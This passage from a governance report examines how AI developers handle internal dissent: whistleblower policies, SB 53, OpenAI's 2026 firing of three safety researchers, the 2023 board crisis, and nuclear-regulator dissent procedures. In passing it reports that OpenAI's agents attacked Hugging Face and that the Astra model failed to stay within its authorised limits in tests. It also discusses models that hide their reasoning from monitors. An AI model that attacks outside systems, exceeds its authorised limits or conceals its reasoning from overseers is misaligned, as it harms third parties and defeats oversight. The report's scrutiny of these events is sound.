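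AIWI's argument for publishing figures as well as policies is that internal channels can be risky for the people who use them. It cites data from the SEC. In 2021, 75% of the people behind successful cases had first reported the problem inside their company, but so had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The 95% alone proves little, because most people report internally first anyway. If the two groups were comparable, those who reported internally would have faced retaliation at about six times the rate of those who went straight to the regulator:

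(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3.

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since successful cases are only some of the reports people make, and a company can hardly punish someone it doesn't know about. But they suggest that a company's promise not to retaliate is weak evidence that reporting is safe unless the company also publishes what happened to the people who relied on that promise.

As of January 2026, no leading developer regularly published figures on how staff used its channel for raising objections. Anthropic had informally shared some information on this as part of a review with the evaluator METR.

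### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, and it protects people who use the channel or report to the authorities. These rights belong to "covered employees", whose work involves dealing with critical safety risks. AIWI lists four duties that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention:

- giving the person who made a report monthly updates during the investigation
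- reporting to officers and directors every quarter on how employees have used the channel
- informing employees of their rights every year
- handling reports about senior leaders through a separate process

OpenAI may well do all of this without saying so in the policy. The quarterly duty is the most useful of the four for getting an objection to the top, because it applies whether or not Compliance thinks the directors should know. But SB 53 doesn't make the numbers public.

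Employees can also go directly to the state. OpenAI tells its staff that they may use the Attorney General's hotline to report potentially catastrophic safety issues or failures to comply with SB 53, without informing the company. Tarn's evaluator could probably have used such a hotline after the chief executive released T4 without the required safeguards. She would have had a weaker case a week earlier, when she only disagreed about how long to wait. SB 53 contains no dissent procedure, so nobody would have had to respond to the substance of her objection.

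Protection outside California is patchier. AIWI notes that Congress hadn't passed a proposed federal law to protect AI whistleblowers. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only whistleblowers who reported to the SEC. An employee who reports only to her manager, as most companies would prefer, isn't covered.

### The dispute over non-disparagement in 2024

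OpenAI published its first policy in October 2024, after a dispute about agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he had given up his equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

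In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about a "right to warn". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* sets out the letter's four principles. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing bans on disparaging the company over risks, provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent organisations, and allow open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

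Anthropic now promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. OpenAI has not adopted the principle on confidential information. OpenAI (2026) says in its introduction to the revised policy that employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The outside authorities listed in the policy are government bodies, so telling a safety nonprofit about a confidential problem is riskier than telling a regulator.

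### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang helped lead the team that makes the formal case that a model is safe enough.

The background was an argument about monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's thinking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of trouble. Some newer designs let a model reason longer while writing less of it down. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people couldn't see. He discussed a proposal with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation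 reprinted in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He also says he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

On 1 September *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made the model more powerful, but that the model showed less of its thinking as a result. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and suspected Greenblatt. Security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak had an obvious reason to be in contact with him. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

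They responded on 8 October with a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they leaked the story or dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They point out that the leak hurt their own efforts to get companies to cooperate. They also write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it.

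The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve the monitorability of its models, and reaffirm that staff can raise concerns internally and externally. It also asks the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They say a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They deny that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns and say OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for that. They promise to forgive good-faith mistakes, and they agree with the letter about monitorability.

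The reasons the three say they heard in private don't quite match what OpenAI has said in public. Korbak says a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI describes a pattern of misconduct but doesn't connect the firings with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety groups. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had never approved Signal for this use, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

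Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself but did not explain what the problem was.

OpenAI may have a good case that it hasn't made public. Employers often keep personnel files private, and a detailed explanation could expose the secrets the company wants to protect. The researchers know what they did but can only infer why OpenAI fired them. Korbak believes it was because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired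 all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He later wrote that part of him wished the cause had been a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### What has emerged since

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October asking what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. By early December OpenAI had apparently still not said publicly what information the three had mishandled.

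OpenAI has since written some rules for working with outsiders. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), the November pilot limits which employees Apollo Research may talk to and requires a record of every formal conversation. An employee on that project now knows much better than Korbak did what is allowed. But the three had asked for clarity to protect close cooperation, which these rules restrict. Thezvi reports that all three see the pilots as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

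In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had promised. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said that Meinke had misrepresented the offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

### What a published rule could have settled

OpenAI's January policy, which predates the dismissals, lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. This supports the company's claim that it had clear policies. However, the policy doesn't specify which channels are approved for talking to an outside investigator whom OpenAI has invited in.

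A page of instructions for the METR investigation could have filled that gap by listing who Korbak could talk to, which apps he could use, how long to keep messages and which subjects to avoid. He would have had little defence for using Signal if the instructions had banned it, and OpenAI couldn't have held it against him if they had allowed it. A written record of approvals would show whether OpenAI authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt, and about what.

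Anthropic's October arrangement with METR included a somewhat similar rule, which listed categories of information that employees should not share, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). Such a rule might not have helped the OpenAI researchers. The leak that started the investigation was about a model's architecture, so the rule would have counted against them if their messages had discussed it.

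No rule could identify the source of the leak or recover the disappeared messages, which might have cleared the researchers or supported the company. A rule also couldn't prove OpenAI's motive, because an employer can enforce a genuine rule only against the people it wants to get rid of. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them and kept their jobs, his explanation becomes more plausible, though OpenAI says it had other reasons too. Checking this would require records of how the company treated similar cases.

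A rule about dismissals might have helped more than a rule about Signal. OpenAI could promise written reasons to anyone it fires who recently raised a safety concern, and have directors who weren't involved review the evidence before the dismissal takes effect. The directors could then publish their conclusion and keep the evidence confidential. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation but doesn't require any of these steps, and it doesn't require the committee that received the researchers' letter to reply.

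## What have leaks, lawsuits and inquiries revealed that company documents did not?

The public knows more about OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 than about any other dispute at the top of an AI company, but OpenAI published very little of that information. Most of the detail came from journalists' sources and from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has his own AI company.

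### Why did OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Its statement that day, quoted in Fortune (2023), gave one reason: he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and tried to bring Altman back. Staff objected to the dismissal, and Microsoft, a major investor, intervened. Altman returned within five days.

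OpenAI's board had the formal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it had much less real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because the company's staff and a large investor could make the decision impossible to carry out. OpenAI's rules alone did not show this limit on the board's power.

In December, OpenAI (2023) announced that two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, were overseeing a review and had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Both men had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

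The summary takes up a few paragraphs of the announcement that OpenAI had returned Altman to the board, and it is more critical of the old directors than of him. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their broad discretion and had described their reasons accurately on 17 November. It also found that they had hurried, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or the company's finances.

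OpenAI also announced reforms, including a whistleblower hotline and a stronger policy on conflicts of interest. But the summary contains no example of anything Altman did to lose the directors' trust, so a reader can't judge whether the directors were right to stop trusting him.

### What came out in court

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Lawyers had questioned Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023 and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, under oath on 1 October 2025. Selected pages of his testimony are on a discussion forum as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

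Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He withheld the memo from Altman because he expected him to make the discussions disappear. He sent it to the independent directors through a disappearing link because he was afraid of a leak. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman.

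No staff handbook describes an escalation path like this one. Sutskever was a director and had the formal right to raise the matter at a board meeting, but he thought he could only do it in secret.

One section of the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, and an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati described what seems to be the same episode in recorded testimony that the court heard on 6 May 2026. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she answered "no".

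This account and WilmerHale's could both be true, though they appear to conflict. The directors may have worried less about the dangers of GPT-4 Turbo than about whether their chief executive was honest about how the company reviewed it. A lawyer could fairly call that a breakdown in trust. Still, most outsiders would want to know that the examples before the directors included a safety review, and OpenAI's summary gives them no reason to suspect it.

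Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the dismissal the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei but didn't know which company had approached the other. He opposed the idea but remembered the other directors as a lot more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. This is one man's recollection, but if it is roughly right, the published summary left out that the directors had considered handing the company to a competitor.

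### How far can the testimony be trusted?

In a lawsuit, the other side can ask where material came from. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked this about the 52-page memo by Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, and the memo looked much weaker afterward. If it had leaked in 2023, many readers would have found its accusations and screenshots convincing.

Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion about the safety board was in question. When Eddy asked why he hadn't talked to the people he named, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. In 2023 he had thought he knew, but he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the board's process was rushed, and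 blamed the directors' inexperience.

So his testimony can't establish whether OpenAI skipped a safety review. Murati's is better evidence, because she was describing a conversation she had taken part in. The memo doesn't corroborate her account, even though it is older and has a different author, because Sutskever got the story from her.

The witnesses also had their own interests. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He had at one point supported removing another director, Helen Toner, from the board after she published an article in October 2023 that he considered close to "obviously inappropriate". Within weeks he was working with her to remove Altman. Murati and Musk both now run companies that compete with OpenAI. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine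 a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Court disclosures also depend on what the lawyers request. Sutskever had written a second memo, about Brockman. Musk's lawyer complained that his side had never received it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it. She also objected repeatedly that questions about how the board had reached its decision were irrelevant to the case. The forum copy of the transcript is missing pages 133 to 165 and 170 to 299. Just before the second gap, Musk's lawyer asks why the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and the answer is missing.

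Most people learn about testimony from the press, which can introduce errors. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's account of the same testimony says she accused Musk. The error is probably Bloomberg's, because the rest of her reported evidence was about Altman.

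Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The verdict didn't settle whether Altman had misled his board, because the court could reject Musk's claims about OpenAI's original mission without deciding that question.

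### The test of GPT-4 in India

Two earlier episodes involve a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, probably the same body as the safety board in Murati's testimony. Keach Hagey, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, described them in a book, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors.

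If this is accurate, the committee formally had something close to a veto, but Microsoft went ahead with the Indian test without its approval. OpenAI's directors might have objected had they known. The case also shows how a joint committee can make it unclear who is responsible. OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft, which ran the test. They could have held their own chief executive responsible for not telling them, but only after someone else had told them.

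Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, and readers can't question her sources as Eddy questioned Sutskever. But Sutskever's deposition allows a small check on her reporting, because Eddy read him two sentences from Hagey's March 2025 article in the *Journal*. Sutskever confirmed one, which said he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to shift so that it could replace Altman. He denied the other, which said he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer, and said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. He had never spoken to Hagey for the article.

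Two sentences are a tiny sample, and neither was about India. But they are consistent with how secondhand accounts tend to be more reliable about what happened than about what somebody was thinking. The claim about the Indian test concerns what happened, so it is probably the more reliable kind.

### Who do OpenAI's safety teams report to?

In OpenAI's published decision chain, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. In July 2026, a leaked memo revealed that the staff who produce the evidence were getting new managers.

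Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. *Wired* saw the memo, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays its contents. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took on a larger role as vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would become interim head of safety systems under her. Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told *Wired* that safety work should influence decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly.

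Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives a decent argument for this. A safety team brought in at the end of development may find a problem only after colleagues have made most of the choices that caused it. The article also gives the opposing argument, that an independent team can be a counterweight to the people whose job is to make a model more capable.

The reorganisation weakens the separation that Fama and Jensen described between running a project and checking it. The chief executive still decides on releases, so no decision right changed on paper. But an evaluator whose test result would delay a model now works under an executive who is also responsible for research. Even if Glaese is scrupulous about this, an outsider weighing a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group would want to know about it. The reorganisation became public because somebody showed a memo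 to a journalist.

The *Financial Times*'s August report on the preparedness team was a second leak, and OpenAI's denial was more informative than the report. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

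The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts, including that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. They disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team, which is partly a dispute about wording. A more useful question is whether anyone still looks at all the risks together. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team did, and OpenAI seems to say that Jain does.

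Details of the leaks also changed slightly from one outlet to the next. Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the head of safety. PYMNTS reported instead that Jain took over the post on an interim basis and that the executive was her superior. Constantin's outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing the story about the preparedness team, but hadn't.

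### When did OpenAI know about the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published an official report on 26 August 2026, giving outsiders a timeline of the July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

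The victim had therefore told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out who was behind it. OpenAI's rules about who advises, who decides and who can reverse a decision were of no use that week, because they all depend on somebody in the company noticing that there is a decision to make. OpenAI can't have moved its safety teams in the July reorganisation in response to the attack, because *Wired* reported the memo on 10 July, the day before the attack began.

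OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing timeline and letting outside researchers investigate. But the organisations that write such reports also decide what the reports cover. METR described its own as a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. That is a sensible subject for a group that evaluates models, but it doesn't include how OpenAI's managers behaved. OpenAI has explained why it wasn't monitoring the model. A full decision record would also include who made that choice, whether anyone objected, and when the chief executive and the directors learned of the attack.

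METR's investigators also relied on help from OpenAI's staff, including Korbak, whom the company later dismissed.

California's lawsuit over the attack may eventually produce the missing information, since lawyers can question executives under oath. Musk's case took more than a year to reach Sutskever's deposition and nearly two years to reach trial. At that pace, California's witnesses would testify in court in 2028.

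### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to a Reuters summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

This release decision seems cautious and to the company's credit, but no published rule required OpenAI to explain it. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning and SB 53's transparency report requirement both apply only when a company deploys a model. Outsiders therefore get a system card for every launch but usually nothing for a cancellation, which is the best evidence they could have that the safety process can stop a release. They also can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay, or whether anyone senior argued for releasing the model anyway.

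### How the routes compare

| Route | Example | Time from event to publication | Who chose what came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The board's reason for dismissing Altman | Same day | The board |
| Leak | The memo on safety teams | Days | The source and the journalist |
| Company report | OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack | About six weeks | OpenAI |
| Commissioned review | WilmerHale's findings on the board crisis | Nearly four months | OpenAI's board, which released a summary |
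| Court evidence | Murati's testimony | Two and a half years | Both sides' lawyers and the court |

Leaks are the only route in the table that is both quick and outside the company's control. They are also the hardest to check, because readers seldom know who the source is or what the source left out. Court evidence is far more detailed, and an opponent has had the chance to test it. But the court heard Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo long after OpenAI had replaced the model, too late for anyone to use it to question the release.

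Company reports fall somewhere in between. They can draw on records that journalists will never see, and a company may be sued for publishing a false report. Their main weakness is omission. Every sentence in WilmerHale's summary may well be accurate, but the summary left out nearly everything that made the later testimony interesting.

### The disputes nobody hears about

Outsiders are much more likely to learn about a dispute if it ended badly. Dismissed employees talk to reporters, and accidents lead to investigations. If a safety team asks for two more weeks of testing and gets them, nobody has much reason to tell a reporter.

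Some invented numbers show how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that a company has 50 serious disagreements over releases. Forty-five end quietly, and five end in a dismissal, a resignation or an accident. If outsiders hear about 2% of the quiet ones and 60% of the others, they can expect to learn of

45 × 0.02 = 0.9 quiet disputes and 5 × 0.6 = 3 bad ones.

About three-quarters of the disputes outsiders know of went badly (3 out of 3.9), compared with one in ten of all disputes. Someone who judged the company by its leaks would think it far more dysfunctional than it is.

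But disputes that end quietly don't always end well. The 45 would include cases where the objector realized she was wrong, and cases where she was right but gave up because her manager was tired of hearing about it. If nothing has gone wrong yet, outsiders can't tell these cases apart. A regulator would most want to find the second kind, but leaks and lawsuits are unlikely to reveal it.

Staff departures reveal little about internal disputes. Tom's Guide lists several from OpenAI in 2026, including Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. It also warns that people leave for many reasons, and that without evidence it would be unfair to assume they shared a disagreement with the company. Readers don't learn which researchers asked for more testing or how often a concern changed a launch.

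The same bias makes it hard to compare companies. Every case here comes from OpenAI, which may handle disputes worse than its competitors, but it also has a rich and angry co-founder who was willing to take it to trial, and more reporters watching it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have presumably had arguments over releases too. Their silence could mean that they settled them fairly or that the people who objected kept quiet.

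## What happened when nuclear and drug regulators published their staff's disagreements?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has two formal dissent procedures of a kind that AI developers mostly lack. One is for objecting to a draft, and the other is for objecting to a position the agency has already taken. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, must publish disagreements among its reviewers whenever it approves a new kind of drug. Both agencies have published staff disagreements for long enough to show what outsiders gain from the practice and what the people who object lose.

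### Objecting to a draft

Before the NRC issues a document such as an inspection report, the staff who worked on it sign to show that they agree. An employee who won't sign can file a *non-concurrence* explaining her reasons and what she would do instead. Under NRC (2020), the document's author, contributors, reviewers and anyone else on the sign-off list can file one, normally after they have tried to settle the matter by talking.

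Her supervisor comments, and a senior manager above the person who will sign the document takes charge of the case. If she asks for a written answer, a coordinator works with her to agree on a summary of the issues, and records what the agency did about each one and why. The document then circulates again with the form attached, and colleagues who had already signed can change their minds. Except in rare circumstances, nobody may issue the document until the senior manager has signed the form. If the document goes to the agency's commissioners, the form goes with it.

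The employee can make the agency answer her before it acts, but she can't veto its decision. Managers are not allowed to blame her for the delay or remove her from the sign-off list to stop her objecting. Under these rules, the evaluator at Tarn, the imaginary company, would have received a written reply before T4 reached any customers.

### Objecting to a decision

A *differing professional opinion* challenges a position that the agency has already adopted. NRC (2023) sets out the steps, with a time goal for each:

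| Step | Who acts | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the case | Program manager | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | Program manager, employee and decision-maker | 10 |
| Appoint a panel | Program manager, with the employee and others | 10 |
| Report | Panel, usually of three experts | 75 |
| Decide | Head of the office or region responsible, or a deputy | 30 |
| File an appeal | Employee | 15 |
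| Decide the appeal | Executive director for operations, or the commissioners | 77 |

The panel is fairly independent. The employee can suggest members, and normally one of them joins the panel. The chair usually comes from a different office, and the panel isn't supposed to consider the employee's qualifications or motives. But the panel only advises the official who decides, and that official normally heads the office that produced the disputed document. The first independent decision therefore comes on appeal.

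A case that uses all the time allowed takes 227 business days, or more than ten months, which is too slow for some decisions. In December 2016 an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, leaving one of its reactors with a single backup generator. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC’s Decision Making*, recounts that the licence let the reactor run in that condition for 10 days, and that the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and at least one member of its staff filed a differing professional opinion. Under the 2023 goals, the first decision on such a case could take 27 weeks and so come months after a 62-day permission had run out. Managers can move faster when safety requires it, but the procedure is better suited to lasting policies than to one urgent decision.

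AI releases look more like the Palo Verde case. A company that copied only the second procedure would often be answering objections to a model it had already replaced.

### Who decides whether the public sees the file?

The NRC doesn't publish its staff's disagreements automatically. Records stay internal while a case is open, but staff may discuss the dispute at an advisory committee's public meetings if they coordinate with their managers. When the case closes, the agency asks the employee who raised the disagreement whether she wants it to consider publishing the records. She can ask the agency to remove her name.

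The official who decided the dispute then has the final say on what to release. This is a conflict of interest, because the file may show that the official rejected the panel's advice. The main protection is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request the records, though the agency can withhold some. If a published differing professional opinion concerns a rule or policy on which the NRC has sought public comments, the official notice must refer to it so that readers of the notice can find the objection.

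A file released in 2010 gives an idea of how much an outsider can reconstruct about a dispute at the NRC. The dispute concerned the agency's plan for closing a long-running safety issue, whether debris from a burst pipe could block the flow of cooling water in an accident. The records that NRC lists begin with an objection filed on 6 October 2008. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Leeds (2008) appointed three named people on 4 November to examine it. An appeal followed, and the papers that NRC (2010) released on 1 June include the July 2009 response from Leeds, whose office was responsible. A reader can see who received the objection, when, and who had to answer. No AI developer has published anything similar about a model release.

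### The earthquake dispute at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. New research suggested that nearby faults, including one discovered in 2008, could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes its licence was based on. Peck therefore thought the reactors were operating outside their licence. He first filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report. When that didn't change the agency's position, he filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013, arguing that the reactors should stop until the owner showed that the equipment could withstand the stronger shaking.

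A panel reviewed Peck's case and disagreed with him. The owner had already assessed the plant against even stronger shaking from another fault, the Hosgri, and the panel accepted that assessment as adequate evidence of safety. Peck replied that the Hosgri assessment used different assumptions and couldn't simply replace the test in the licence. The head of the reactor office rejected his case in May 2014, and the executive director rejected his appeal that September.

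The Associated Press reported on Peck's leaked objection in August 2014, before the procedure ended. The NRC published the file the following month, after deciding the appeal. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, used the objection in a petition against the plant, and a Senate committee examined the dispute in December.

Peck lost, and the reactors kept running. But the published file let outside engineers argue about the disagreement itself, which was whether one earthquake assessment could substitute for another. Without the file, they would have had only an anonymous leak and the agency's assurances. The file can't prove who was right about the danger. No damaging earthquake has happened since, but this is weak evidence for the agency because such earthquakes would be rare even if Peck was right.

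### How often did objections change anything?

Formal objections are uncommon. An NRC poster charts the non-concurrences filed each year from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25, while the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions annually. Most disagreements are presumably settled in conversation, which leaves no record.

It is harder to say how many objections succeeded. The non-concurrence form has boxes for the outcome, including one for employees who agreed with some changes but still objected. One published form, about an assessment of a next-generation reactor, has the boxes for agreement and continued disagreement both ticked, with handwritten notes beside them (NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*). Counting the ticked boxes on all the published forms would leave out employees who never asked for publication.

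A high success rate would not prove much either. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed both procedures for the NRC and concluded that the number of cases can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. More objections might mean that decisions have become worse or that employees are more willing to object. The people Harrison interviewed widely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer.

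Some objectors did get the NRC to act. Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer there, argued in the early 1990s against rules that let plants keep using some cracked steam generator tubes. In 2001 an advisory committee found merit in several of his arguments but did not think the rules had to be withdrawn. The agency planned more research in response.

The procedures also take a lot of staff time. Harrison's interviewees thought the effort spent on a case should match its importance, and his review confirmed from the agency's tracking data that slowness was a problem. Seven years later, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) similarly recommended that the response to a dissent depend on its importance to safety. This is sensible as long as someone other than the manager being challenged judges the importance.

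### Were the staff afraid to object?

The NRC has asked its employees about this for decades. In 1994 only 25% thought the climate for filing a differing professional opinion was favourable, while 40% thought it wasn't. Some said that filing one was "suicidal to your career". A study the agency released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) collects the later results:

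| Employees who said that | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It was safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| They could speak the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tried to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

The first two figures improved a great deal, almost entirely before 2009. The surveys can't show whether the dissent procedures caused the improvement, because the agency was also changing in other ways.

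The formal procedures still had a poor reputation in 2015. About a third of employees thought using them harmed a career, and half didn't know whether it did. About 62% said they would be willing to file a case, and about 15% said they wouldn't. Of those who wouldn't, 82% (roughly one employee in eight overall) said the reason was fear of negative consequences.

Some evidence suggests that the fear was justified. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported in 2010 on employees who said their performance ratings had fallen because they filed non-concurrences. In several cases, the rating had fallen in the period right after the filing. The inspector general couldn't establish that the filings caused the lower ratings, and an employee whose work was getting worse might also end up in more disputes. But colleagues who heard about such cases would probably believe that filing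 had hurt the ratings, even without proof.

The agency also surveyed the people who had filed objections, and many believed they had suffered for objecting. It redacted the exact figures to protect their anonymity, because few people had filed cases and some of their names were already public from the objections it had published. An AI company with a small evaluation team would face the same problem, and could partly avoid it by removing names from the dissents or combining several years of survey results.

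Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, identifies the study's author as Renee Pedersen, who had run both procedures for years and retired the month the study circulated inside the agency. Lochbaum, who worked on nuclear safety for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, had obtained the study through an information request. His headline goes further than Pedersen, who wrote that the data did not conclusively show a chilled environment or pervasive reprisal, but that there was room for improvement. Readers can compare his headline with her conclusions because they have the study.

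### How the FDA publishes disagreements about drugs

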